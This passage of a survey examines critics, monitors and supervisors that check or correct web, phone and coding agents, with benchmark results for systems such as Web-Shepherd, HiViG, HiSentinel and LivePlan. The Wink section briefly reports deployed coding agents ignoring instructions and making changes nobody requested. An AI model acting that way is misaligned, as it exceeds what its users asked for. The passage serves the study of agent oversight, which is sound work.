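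WebOperator uses simple rules to guess whether an action is destructive. It flags presses of the Enter key and clicks on buttons, except buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". It does not flag clicks on links, so it would flag a "Cancel Order" button but not a "View Order" link. After the action, the system checks the browser's network requests. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change something on the server. By this test, only about 37% of the flagged actions were destructive. Some of those could also be undone, such as adding a product to a wish list, which sends the same kind of request as buying it.

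The search postpones destructive actions and, after one has run, discards all earlier states. On 155 *WebArena* tasks, adding a basic tree search lowered the agent's success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%. The rate stayed at 51.6% when the researchers added these precautions and a faster way to return to earlier pages. It rose to 58.7% with better rules for choosing the next action, and to 60.0% when the system first tested each return in a separate browser tab.

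The same experiments also tested a much simpler check. Before an action ran, a program tested whether the button existed and was enabled, or whether the web address was valid. If the action failed this test, the program prompted the model for another one. This raised the success rate of an agent without tree search from 49.0% to 53.5%, or seven more tasks, and slightly reduced the number of actions it generated.

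Irreversible actions also limit best-of-N selection. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable flight. By the time a judge can compare the finished attempts, the user has paid for all of them. However, a judge can safely choose among eight proposed clicks, because none of them has been carried out.

### Errors that surface late

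Even when an agent could undo a mistake, it may notice too late. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that agents carry out in isolated containers. They combined seven models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three agent programs. Of 1,794 runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted annotations of the failures, and two people reviewed each one. They marked three points:

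- The decisive error, which determined the failure, came at step 7 in the median run.
- Lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course, came at around step 12.
- The first visible sign of failure came at around step 16, in runs that had one.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong directory. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the directory was not a repository.

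The median gap between error and lock-in within a run was only one step, even though the medians themselves are about five steps apart. There was no gap in 39% of the failed runs, while in 239 runs it was longer than ten steps. A critic that checks every five steps would therefore often be too late to correct the error.

"Lock-in" is judged in hindsight, though. It means that the agent did not recover, even if it could have. The agent with the misplaced website could presumably have moved the files at step 23. Like the web and computer-use agents in the previous section, these agents often recovered without help. Of the successful runs, 71% contained at least one error, and successful recoveries took a median of five steps.

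Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect failures in real time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. Of the runs it flagged, 82% had passed lock-in, but it flagged at most 28.8% of all the runs that had. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in. The paper on HiSentinel, a critic for coding agents discussed below, cites this last result, along with the medians, as a reason to check actions before they run. But a monitor that answered the question perfectly would have flagged no run before lock-in, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. A test of prevention would need the monitor to judge whether the next action is a mistake.

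In 57.9% of the failures, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Unverified assumptions alone caused 30.7%, and neglected requirements caused 14.9%. A critic could catch many of these errors without special knowledge, by comparing the proposed action with the task and the earlier output.

### A checklist for web agents

Web-Shepherd is a process reward model that writes a checklist from the user's instruction, then compares each proposed action with it. For the cancelled order, the items might be to open the order history, find the latest cancelled order and report its total. The items are fairly broad, so an agent that applies two filters in an unusual sequence doesn't lose points.

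For each proposed action, the model writes feedback and then answers "Yes", "No" or "In Progress" for every item. The score uses the probabilities of these answers. For a checklist with L items,

r = (1/L) · Σₗ [Pₗ(Yes) + 0.5 · Pₗ(In Progress)].

Suppose the agent proposes to open the right order, #000000170, and the probabilities for the three items are 0.9, 0.2 and 0 for "Yes" and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 for "In Progress". The items then contribute 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, and r is 0.5. Opening #000000177 instead should lower the value for the second item.

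To train the model, Kim and colleagues had people record correct runs on real websites. They then had several language models propose actions on the same pages, and treated up to five that differed from the recorded action as wrong. They used rules to remove some proposals that were probably valid alternatives. This produced about 40,000 comparisons.

The Web-Shepherd evaluation used 165 tasks from WebArena-lite, a subset of WebArena with corrected scoring. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and executed the one Web-Shepherd scored highest. The table shows success rates.

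| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.5% | 39.4% |

With the larger Web-Shepherd as judge, GPT-4o-mini gained 10.9 points, or 18 tasks, and did better than GPT-4o without a judge. But when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, GPT-4o solved 44 tasks, down from 52 on its own. A stronger agent's usual choice is often its best one, and a weak judge can replace it with something worse. In a separate test with known correct actions, GPT-4o-mini with a checklist ranked the right action first at every step in 15% of the *WebArena* tasks, while the larger Web-Shepherd did so in 85%. However, on tasks involving GitLab, a site for software projects, this trained judge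 lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 56.3% to 46.9%, a difference of only three tasks out of 32.

Kim and colleagues also tested revision. When a proposed action scored lower than the previous action, GPT-4o-mini revised it using the written feedback. With the larger Web-Shepherd, revision raised success to 27.9%, a gain of 4.2 percentage points, or seven tasks. This is much less than the gain from selection, but the comparison is uneven because selection gave the judge five proposals at every step, while revision produced a new one only when the score dropped. In the 30 failed runs that the researchers plotted, scores mostly stayed flat, so an agent that was stuck may often have received no feedback.

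Some of Web-Shepherd's mistakes came from having to predict what an action would do. For example, it gave a low score to scrolling down a page when the needed information was just out of view. It also overlooked the effects of earlier actions, and sometimes wrote a checklist that required a filter the site didn't have.

### A critic for phone screens

Training a critic requires examples of wrong actions, which are scarce. Public datasets for GUI agents consist almost entirely of expert demonstrations, according to *OS-Oracle* (2025), so its pipeline creates mistakes from existing trajectories. These mistakes follow four error patterns, including failed operations and poor recovery from an error.

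GUI-Critic-R1 comes from *Look Before You Leap*, a 2025 paper by Wanyan and colleagues that has the same title as the 2026 paper on clean and silent failures discussed earlier. They had a language model propose actions on screens from successful phone tasks and used rules to identify the wrong ones. They then had GPT-4o check the labels and discarded the examples on which it disagreed. When they replaced the model's mistakes with random actions, the critic's accuracy on phone tasks with new instructions fell from 69.2% to 50.5%. Random mistakes seem to be too obvious to teach a critic much about real ones.

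The critic describes the screenshot, predicts what the action will do, and judges whether it's right. It also suggests a better action if necessary. Training starts with imitation of examples and continues with reinforcement learning. The reward for each critique is

0.8 × verdict + 0.1 × suggestion + 0.1 × format,

where each term is 1 if that part is acceptable and 0 otherwise. A suggestion counts as acceptable if another language model finds it similar to the reference action.

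On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on an emulated phone, the critic raised an agent's success rate from 22.4% to 27.6%, or six more tasks. In one example, it stopped the agent from pressing the delete button when the user wanted to rename an audio recording. The same 7-billion-parameter model without the critic's training lowered the success rate to 20.3%. GPT-4o left the rate unchanged when it checked each action beforehand, but raised it to 25.0% when it checked afterwards. The researchers attribute this difference to GPT-4o's difficulty in predicting what an action will do, since it no longer has to predict the result once it can see the new screen.

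GUI-Critic-R1 was less accurate than GPT-4o on unfamiliar material. It judged 58.8% of actions correctly in new phone apps, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4o, and 63.1% on websites, compared with 68.5%. Its input is also limited to the current screenshot and a text record of earlier actions.

### HiViG, step by step

Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, try to fix two weaknesses of such critics, their poor memory and their reliance on what the agent writes about its clicks. Their system, HiViG, works as follows:

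1. The critic compares the screenshots from before and after the last action. It notes whether anything changed and updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved.
2. The agent reads the summary and proposes an action, such as a click at particular coordinates.
3. The system draws a red X on the screenshot at those coordinates.
4. The critic identifies what is under the X, compares it with the agent's stated intention, predicts how the screen will change, and decides whether this would help with the task.
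5. If the verdict is "Good", the action runs. If it is "Bad", the agent receives one of 12 error types and an explanation, and proposes a replacement.

The critic checks only one proposal per step, so the replacement runs unchecked.

Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on 52,000 examples from successful runs. A larger model changed correct actions into plausible mistakes and wrote the explanations. For correct actions, it could see the next screenshot, so the critic learned to predict effects that had really occurred. Without these real effects, a Qwen3-VL-32B agent's success rate on web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%. The researchers also hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the examples, so the critic had to rely on the screen.

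The table shows success rates for an agent based on Gemini-3-Flash.

| Help for the agent | Web, 154 tasks | Phone, 138 tasks | Windows, 145 tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
| Scalar scores, OpenCUA prompt | 29.9% | 57.2% | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| Scalar scores, SE-WSM prompt | 30.5% | 57.2% | 35.1% | 40.9% |
| Untrained critic, 8 billion parameters | 26.6% | 55.1% | 37.9% | 39.9% |
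| Untrained critic, 32 billion parameters | 29.9% | 55.8% | 37.9% | 41.2% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| HiViG | 45.5% | 61.6% | 44.2% | 50.4% |

These results come from single runs, so small differences mean little. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B with the SE-WSM judge scored 11.7% on the web tasks in one run and averaged 16.5% over three. HiViG's 15-point gain on the web is clearly larger than this variation. Over three runs with Qwen, HiViG raised the average success rate from 12.6% to 25.5% on the web and from 44.4% to 51.9% on phones, but only from 35.1% to 36.7% on Windows. GUI-Critic-R1, which was trained for phones, also raised this weaker agent's success rate there, to 49.0%.

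Scores may still be useful before an action, despite the poor results of the scalar judges. Those judges were prompted models with no training as judges, and they chose between only two candidates, to match the compute used by one revision. Web-Shepherd was trained as a judge and chose among five. If each candidate independently has a 50% chance of being right, at least one is right 75% of the time with two candidates and 97% of the time with five. Candidates from the same model are usually more alike than independent ones, but a judge still has little choice with only two.

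Lee and colleagues tested the parts of HiViG separately on the web tasks:

| Part of HiViG | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.0% | 30.5% |
| Check of the action only | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| History summary only | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the summary, which doesn't check the proposed action. Adding the check to the summary raised Gemini's success by four tasks (2.6 points) and Qwen's by three tasks. The Gemini agent normally keeps only the last two screenshots, so the summary gives it information about earlier screens. Kamoi and colleagues' objection to unfair baselines applies here, because an agent could keep such a summary without a critic. It may not need special training to do so. When a model of the same size without that training wrote the summaries, Qwen's success rate was 24.7%, nearly as high as with the full system.

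The summary can also preserve a mistake. In one phone task, the agent tried to delete an alarm but only closed its detailed settings, and the critic recorded a successful deletion. An agent that relies on this record has no reason to check the alarm again. The check also failed on finer details, such as a click on dark red when the task required red.

HiViG increased the average time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds with Qwen as the agent. With the summary alone, a step took 11.5 seconds.

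### Allow, redirect or pause

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSentinel, a critic that reads the task, the run so far and the coding agent's next proposed action. HiSentinel then allows the action, redirects the agent with a suggested correction, or pauses until a person supplies missing information or permission.

To produce the training labels, GPT-5.5 examined actions from recorded runs together with what happened next. It was told to recommend an intervention only if this would make the agent more likely to complete the task, and to allow an imperfect action if the agent was already correcting the problem. Human reviewers rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions. More examples of pausing came from real sessions in which a coding agent had asked a developer a question.

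In use, HiSentinel can't see what happens next. The researchers therefore trained a larger "teacher" model that could see the recorded outcome, and a small "student" that could not. Apart from a scaling factor, the student's loss is

L = L_label + λ · m · KL(teacher ‖ student).

The first term penalises wrong answers among the three options. KL measures how far the student's probabilities for intervening or not are from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of the KL term. The gate m is 1 if the teacher was right and having the outcome as input raised its confidence in the right answer, and 0 otherwise. The student thus learns which signs available before an action tend to lead to trouble. A separately trained module writes the message to the agent.

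The labels are still judgements. Each recorded run shows only one continuation, so nobody knows what would have happened with the other choice.

The researchers tested HiSentinel on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini, which consists of real software issues, and on 100 tasks from Ask or Assume, which hides important details so that the agent may need to ask for them. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

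| Coding agent | Critic | 50 software issues | 100 tasks with hidden details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | none | 30% | 23% |
| | 0.6 billion parameters | 36% | 28% |
| | 1.7 billion parameters | 44% | 33% |
| Devstral Small 2 | none | 20% | 19% |
| | 0.6 billion parameters | 26% | 24% |
| | 1.7 billion parameters | 30% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 60% | 58% |
| | 1.7 billion parameters | 66% | 61% |

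All ten comparisons favour HiSentinel, but the samples are small. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 amount to three tasks on each test and could easily be due to chance. The largest gain, 14 points for Qwen3-Coder, came from eight tasks that succeeded only with HiSentinel and one that succeeded only without it. If the two outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 4% of the time.

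An engineering test also suggests how uncertain the seven-task gain is. To save time, the researchers reused stored calculations from one step to the next, which in principle shouldn't affect the verdicts. But tiny numerical differences changed 13 of 896 verdicts on identical inputs, and the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18, a drop of more than half the gain.

In the Qwen3-Coder runs, the larger HiSentinel intervened 242 times on the 50 issues. The researchers rated 109 of these interventions as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. One beneficial intervention concerned Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The agent tried to suppress a misleading warning, but its edit consisted of an empty branch that still let the warning through. HiSentinel blocked the edit and prompted the agent to make a more focused fix. The agent then moved the relevant check earlier in the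 code, and all the tests passed.

Learning from hindsight seems to have helped. Qwen3-Coder solved 44% of the issues with the full method, 36% with a teacher that couldn't see outcomes, and 34% with no teacher. The two weaker versions raised fewer false alarms but missed more necessary interventions. The researchers argue that a coding agent can often recognise a mistaken objection and carry on, while a missed error takes effect.

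### Why some critics help and others harm

Overall accuracy doesn't explain the difference between HiViG and GUI-Critic-R1. On OS-Critic-Bench, a test set of proposed actions labelled right or wrong, HiViG's critic scored 59.3% and GUI-Critic-R1 59.5%. But they made different kinds of errors. Let T be the share of all actions that are correct and that the critic accepts. Then F1 = 2T/(2T + 1 − accuracy), which gives

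T = F1 · (1 − accuracy) / (2 · (1 − F1)).

For HiViG's critic, with an F1 score of 71.4%, T is about 0.51. Lee and colleagues also report that it rejected only 1.9% of correct actions, so about 52% of the actions in the test set must be correct. The same formula and GUI-Critic-R1's F1 score of 68.8% then give the other rates:

| Critic | Correct actions rejected | Wrong actions caught |
|---|---|---|
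| HiViG | 1.9% | about 18% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | about 14% | about 31% |

HiViG's critic misses most mistakes but rarely rejects correct actions. If 9% of the actions in a live run are wrong, as in the runs that Wan and colleagues labelled, about half of HiViG's rejections would be justified, compared with fewer than one in five of GUI-Critic-R1's. In a 15-step run, GUI-Critic-R1 would reject about two correct actions, while HiViG's critic would reject about one every four runs. These estimates are rough because live mistakes differ from those in the test set, but they are consistent with the harm GUI-Critic-R1 did and the small gain from HiViG's check once the summary is in place.

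A false rejection is particularly hard to notice before execution because the blocked action never produces the next screen, which would usually confirm that it worked. This makes a critic's missing knowledge of an application a serious problem. In one error that Shang and colleagues describe, the critic expected "!" in a spreadsheet reference where the program used a full stop. Such a critic could block the correct formula repeatedly.

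Checking the screen prevents some errors of both kinds. In one web task, the agent wrote that it would click "Sales", but its coordinates pointed to "Catalog". GUI-Critic-R1 accepted the click because the stated plan was sensible, while HiViG's critic rejected it after checking what was under the red X marking the click location. When Lee and colleagues trained the critic without this marker, Qwen's success rate fell from 25.3% to 20.8% on the web and from 51.5% to 46.4% on phones. Apparently, a critic has difficulty identifying what the agent is about to click when it receives the coordinates only as numbers.

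A critic also needs to know the task and what the agent has already done. In the Terminal-Bench study, giving the monitor the task's main requirements as well as the task's name raised the share of locked-in runs it found from 18.2% to 28.8%. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%. A record of earlier steps can help the agent avoid repeating a failed action. GUI-Critic-R1 approved a click in a map app that failed to open the route planner, and the agent then repeated the click. HiViG's summary recorded the failed attempt, so the agent could try something else.

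The evidence for judging an action by its effect on the whole task is more indirect. HiSentinel's labels follow this standard, and 45% of its interventions were beneficial, compared with three of 284 for SWE-PRM, a critic that comments every five steps (covered in the next section). But the two systems differ in many other ways, and nobody trained an otherwise identical HiSentinel to object to every local mistake. HiViG's critic also helped, even though it learned from correct and altered single actions. The standard probably matters most for coding agents, which often take untidy steps that they later fix themselves.

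HiSentinel did better when it intervened more, while HiViG's critic is useful partly because it rarely intervenes. The difference may come from how much harm a mistaken objection does. A coding agent can inspect the file and ignore bad advice, whereas a GUI agent with a limit of 15 steps may be diverted from its task. Qwen3-Coder also failed on 70% of the issues without help, so there were few successes for a mistaken objection to spoil.

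For irreversible actions, the threshold should depend on the possible damage as well. Suppose an action is wrong with probability q, a wrong action costs D if it runs, and blocking a correct one costs c. Blocking is better when q·D > (1 − q)·c, or

q > c/(c + D).

If a needless block wastes one step and cancelling the wrong order is as bad as losing 99 steps, the critic should block a cancellation once the chance of error reaches 1%. Opening the wrong order page wastes only about one step, the same as a needless block, so the threshold there is 50%. These experiments counted completed tasks and did not measure such damage separately, so an agent that deleted the wrong file received the same score as one that ran out of steps.

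## Correcting an agent after it has acted

After an action has run, a judge can see its effect in the new screen, the test output or the finished answer instead of having to predict it. The difficulty is then repairing any mistake. An agent that has opened the wrong order can press the back button, but apps, code repositories and live shops differ in how much they let an agent undo. Researchers have tried correcting agents after a single step, at intervals during a task, and after the whole attempt.

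### Undoing a single step

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *BacktrackAgent*, let a phone agent take back an action after seeing what it did. Each step works as follows:

1. A generator proposes an action from the task, the current page and the earlier actions, and the system carries it out.
2. An ordinary program checks that the action was valid and that the page changed. An action that changes nothing counts as an error unless it declares the task complete.
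3. A trained judge compares the pages before and after the action and decides whether it helped with the task.
4. If either check fails, the system returns to the earlier page. A "reflector" then proposes another action, knowing which ones have already failed at this step and what page they led to. The checks run again, up to a fixed number of times.

The judge was trained on mistakes the generator made when redoing steps from recorded tasks. The reflector's training data also included a fifth of the generator's correct actions, so that it would learn to keep a correct action when the judge wrongly flagged it.

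The agent reached the right final page on 54.1% of 2,689 tasks from Mobile3M, a dataset of 49 real phone apps, compared with 48.5% without the checks. The judge accounted for nearly all of the gain. The program that looks for invalid actions added only 0.3 points on its own. The table shows what happened to individual actions, as shares of all actions.

| | Flagged as an error | Of these, changed by the reflector | Not flagged |
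|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 8.48% | 2.37% made right | 10.98% |
| Correct actions | 2.81% | 0.78% made wrong | 77.73% |

The formula for whole tasks also works for single steps. Here 19.5% of the actions were wrong, the recovery rate was 12.2% and the disruption rate was 1.0%, so the break-even failure rate is about 7%. If the recovery and disruption rates stayed the same, this loop would make an agent less accurate if it got fewer than 7% of its steps wrong. Wu and colleagues report that the reflector corrected 39% of flagged actions, but this figure seems to include correct actions that it left unchanged. It repaired 28% of the flagged actions that were wrong.

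Accuracy per action rose from 80.5% to 82.1%, a net gain of only 1.6 points, but the gain compounds over a task. Tasks in the test set average nearly five steps. If steps were independent, the higher accuracy would make five correct steps in a row about 10% more likely, which is close to the measured improvement.

Mobile3M contains stored results for the available actions on each page, so the system "undid" an action by looking up the old page rather than returning a live app to an earlier state. The study's other dataset had no such results, so the researchers only marked the proposed action on the old screenshot. When they did the same on Mobile3M, the gain from backtracking dropped from 5.7 points to 0.7. This is good evidence that a judge benefits from seeing the real result, but the experiment didn't test how the system would handle an app that can't go back. The checks also roughly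 doubled the time per step.

Qian (2026), in *VisCritic*, compares the two screens more directly. One image network encodes both screenshots as small patches, with features Fᵢ before the action and F′ᵢ after it. The critic subtracts them and gives more weight to patches that changed more:

Δᵢ = F′ᵢ − Fᵢ, αᵢ = exp(‖Δᵢ‖/β) / Σⱼ exp(‖Δⱼ‖/β), v = Σᵢ αᵢ·Δᵢ.

The temperature β controls how heavily the critic weights the largest changes, and v summarises the change. Another network uses the patch differences, the action and the instruction to estimate the probability that the action worked, a progress score from −1 to 1, and an error type such as "no-op" or "wrong target". If the probability is below 0.5, the agent starts a fixed recovery procedure.

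Qian built the roughly 202,000 training examples from existing trajectories without new human labels. Some negative examples pair a real screen change with the wrong action or the wrong resulting page. Others show no change, and still others come from failed runs, after the point where the run seemed to diverge from a successful one. In a manual check of 500 error-type labels, agreement was 81.4%.

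The table gives results for an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL. Mind2Web scores single steps on websites, and the other benchmarks score whole tasks. OSWorld consists of desktop tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent alone | With GUI-Critic-R1 | With VisCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, 252 tasks | 47.3% | 51.8% | 54.1% |
| WebArena, 812 tasks | 22.8% | 26.5% | 29.4% |
| AndroidWorld, 34 tasks | 24.6% | 28.2% | 29.8% |
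| OSWorld, 369 tasks | 14.2% | 17.4% | 17.1% |

The WebArena result is the most convincing because the gain of 6.6 points amounts to more than 50 tasks on a benchmark that was not in the training data. The AndroidWorld result is weak because its advantage over the best competing method is not statistically significant. The reported 29.8% is also not a possible average for three runs of 34 tasks, since 30 total successes would give 29.4% and 31 would give 30.4%. Qian did not test the recovery procedure separately, so the share of the gain that comes from better detection is unknown.

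In a controlled comparison, VisCritic reached an F1 score of 84.6%, compared with 66.2% for a critic that received changes as text. The gap was largest for changes that are hard to put into words, such as a highlighted button. VisCritic is weak on small changes in text, and Qian gives the example of a counter that goes from 3 to 4. It would probably also accept the mistake with the cancelled order, because clicking #000000177 opens an order page just as clicking #000000170 would, and the two pages differ in little more than a few characters.

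Returning to an earlier state isn't enough by itself. The rollback that Vasudev and colleagues tested also undid the latest action, and it mostly lowered success. BacktrackAgent's reflector at least has information about which action to avoid and what that action led to.

### Advice during a coding task

A coding agent seldom needs to have its changes reverted, because it can edit the file again, so a critic can simply give advice. Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues took this approach in *When Agents Go Astray* (2025) with SWE-PRM, which comments every five steps. It uses a taxonomy of errors typical of long runs, such as redundant exploration, loops of tool calls and failure to stop.

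Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics for the same job. Every five or ten steps, the critic checks for 12 categories of error in specification, reasoning and coordination, inspired by SWE-PRM. For each category it reports whether the error is present, with evidence and a way to recover, and whether the agent is still on track. It then gives brief guidance without commands or code. After step 100 of 150, the system also reminds the agent how many steps remain.

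The critic first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. After this stage, only 29% of its critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of its teacher's. The researchers then had the critic write ten critiques at each point and a language model choose the best, f₊, and the worst, f₋. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the critic to make the first more likely relative to the second, by maximising

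log σ(β·log[π(f₊)/π₀(f₊)] − β·log[π(f₋)/π₀(f₋)]),

where π is the probability that the critic writes a critique and π₀ is that probability before this stage. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed, and with the change in log-probability in place of a reward model's score.

The table shows results for critics with 4 billion parameters on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The last two columns show how often the agent submitted any solution within the limit.

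| Coding agent | Solved alone | With untrained critic | With trained critic | Submitted alone | Submitted with trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 74.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 58.4% | 99.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 36.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
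| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Training matters, since the untrained critic did little for most agents and harmed GPT-OSS-120B. But some of the gain for GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B probably comes from the reminder to submit, which an agent could receive without a critic. The reminder can't explain much of the gain for GPT-OSS-120B or o3-mini, because they almost always submitted anyway. Gandhi and colleagues report results for whichever interval worked better for each critic, which slightly favours the critics. None of these agents solved more than 22% of the issues without a critic, so the critics had few chances to turn a success into a failure.

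The title distinguishes steering from solving, which matters for interpreting such gains. When Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the critic and gave only general guidance, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the issues. When Opus could also propose code and commands, the figure rose to 40.6%. However, in 23 of 50 sampled tasks, Qwen3-32B then copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch directly from the critic, compared with one task under general guidance. The larger gain therefore comes partly from Opus solving the issues for Qwen. A small critic is less able to supply solutions, and critics with 8 billion parameters did no better when their training data included detailed fixes.

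Written feedback also seems to suit these agents better than scores. *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) found that using numeric step scores to choose among actions before running them lowered the share of solved issues from 57% to 51% on 100 tasks.

Advice at fixed intervals can come at the wrong moment. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent opened the exact location of a bug at step 10, just before its adviser told it to keep exploring. The adviser suggested a fix after step 15, but the agent had already decided to finish.

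LivePlan separates the decision to intervene from the advice. Fixed rules look for signs of trouble, such as editing before finding the bug, submitting without testing, looping, or spending too many consecutive steps on one phase. A stronger language model suggests the next step only when the rules detect such a sign. For the more serious signs, LivePlan also blocks the pending action, up to five times in a row.

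The researchers compared several methods on three coding agents, using 264 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues. The table shows the total results across the three agents, relative to a run without help.

| Method | Failures rescued | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| New plan from a stronger model, then a complete rerun | 63 | 60 |
| LivePlan's rules with ready-made messages | 68 | 44 |
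| Adviser every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |

The adviser that gave advice every five steps rescued slightly more runs than LivePlan but lost four times as many. LivePlan intervened in 83% to 94% of runs, but less often within each run than the other adviser, and for two of the agents it made fewer than half as many interventions. The rules still led to losses when used with ready-made messages, so the content of the advice must matter too.

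Chance affects all these counts. Without any intervention, DeepSeek-V3 gave consistent results on only 222 of the 264 tasks. LivePlan lost only two of that agent's successes, which is surprisingly few given this variation. The overall difference of 33 lost successes is still large enough to take seriously.

### A supervisor that runs its own checks

An adviser that only reads the agent's record can't find an error that left no trace there. Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) give an example from data science in *ADAPRA*. An agent had to classify 158,538 voice clips into 12 commands. A wrong file path made every clip load as silence, so the agent labelled them all "unknown", but no error message appeared. Their supervisor opened the file of predictions, noticed that the probabilities were identical for every clip, and traced the fault to the path, which the agent then fixed.

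AdaPRA gives the supervisor its own terminal and read-only access to the agent's files. Every 10 or 20 turns, and whenever the agent wants to finish, the supervisor evaluates the work against a list of criteria, such as whether the agent has compared its first working model with a stronger type. The supervisor estimates the probability that the agent has met each criterion and how important the criterion is at this stage. The agent receives only criteria with an importance of at least 0.5 and a probability below 0.6, each with a suggested fix. In an earlier version, the agent received the full list, including the many criteria it had passed. It then tended to do much the same thing next whether or not the list contained a failure.

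The supervisor began with 19 criteria, most derived from earlier runs on the easier tasks, and could add others for a particular task. The table shows the average percentile on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Each figure uses the best of five attempts.

| Set-up | 38 easier competitions | 54 harder competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, files deleted between attempts | 44.5 | 21.3 |
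| Files kept between attempts | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Files kept, DataPRM scores each step | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| Files kept, supervisor only reads | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| Files kept, full AdaPRA | 69.0 | 36.1 |

On the easier competitions, most of the gain came from keeping the agent's files, which isn't correction. On the harder ones, supervision accounted for 10.6 points of the 14.8-point gain. DataPRM, a trained judge that also runs code but scores each step separately, did worse than no supervision. A step can be correct in itself while the agent makes the larger mistake of settling for the first model that works.

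Choosing the best of five attempts requires the true scores, which a user wouldn't have. But supervision also raised the average score, from 51.3 to 61.0 on the easier competitions and from 26.2 to 32.1 on the harder ones. The supervisor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the agent on a smaller open model, so some of the improvement may come from the supervisor's greater knowledge. The supervisor accounted for 75% of the cost of a run on the harder competitions.

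Naik and colleagues also varied the interval between reviews, with one attempt at each easier competition. The average percentile was 48.4 without supervision, 52.7 with a review every 5 turns, 56.4 with one every 10, and 49.9 with one every 20. With only 38 competitions, the exact best interval is uncertain, but the pattern fits a trade-off between interrupting the agent too often and correcting it too late.

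### Wink at Meta

Most tests of mid-task advice use benchmarks, but *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system for Meta's own coding assistant. The researchers first used a language model to classify about 42,800 real trajectories and found misbehaviour in 29.2%. In 16.0% the agent did not follow instructions, in 14.0% it repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly, in 6.6% it made changes nobody had requested, and in 5.2% it got stuck in a loop. Some trajectories had more than one problem.

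Wink reads the trajectory at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. If it detects one of these problems, it adds a reminder to the agent's conversation as soon as the advice is ready. The user doesn't see the reminder. Because the agent doesn't wait for it, the advice can arrive too late, after the agent has already recovered.

For 15 days, the researchers switched Wink on for a random half of the traffic. The share of tool calls that failed dropped from 5.29% to 5.07%, a relative reduction of 4.2%. Tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. All three differences were statistically significant. Sessions also took 4.3% less time, but this difference could be due to chance. These effects are small, but they come from a randomised comparison with real users, which is rare in this field.

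The same paper reports that the agent "recovered" in 90.9% of the 5,194 cases with a single intervention. This much larger number needs more caution because a language model judged recovery by reading the next 15 steps and checking that the misbehaviour had stopped and that the agent was making progress. An agent could stop rereading the same file, go on to write faulty code, and still count as recovered. The study did not measure whether the final code was right.

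Selecting only single-intervention cases also raises the figure, because an agent that keeps misbehaving is likely to get a second reminder and be excluded. The rate was 79.1% in conversations with several interventions and 84.9% across all 10,554 trajectories. When the researchers checked tens of the judge's verdicts by hand, 85.7% of the recovery verdicts were correct. They consider the estimate conservative because the judge counted unclear cases as failures to recover.

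Some agents would also have stopped misbehaving on their own. In a separate experiment, Nanda and colleagues compared trajectories with and without reminders. The detector found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks when agents received reminders and 18.6% when they did not. This relative reduction of about a fifth is a better guide to the reminders' effect than the recovery rate. Among the failures to recover that the researchers examined, the most common reason (37%) was that the agent ignored the advice.

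### Trying the whole task again

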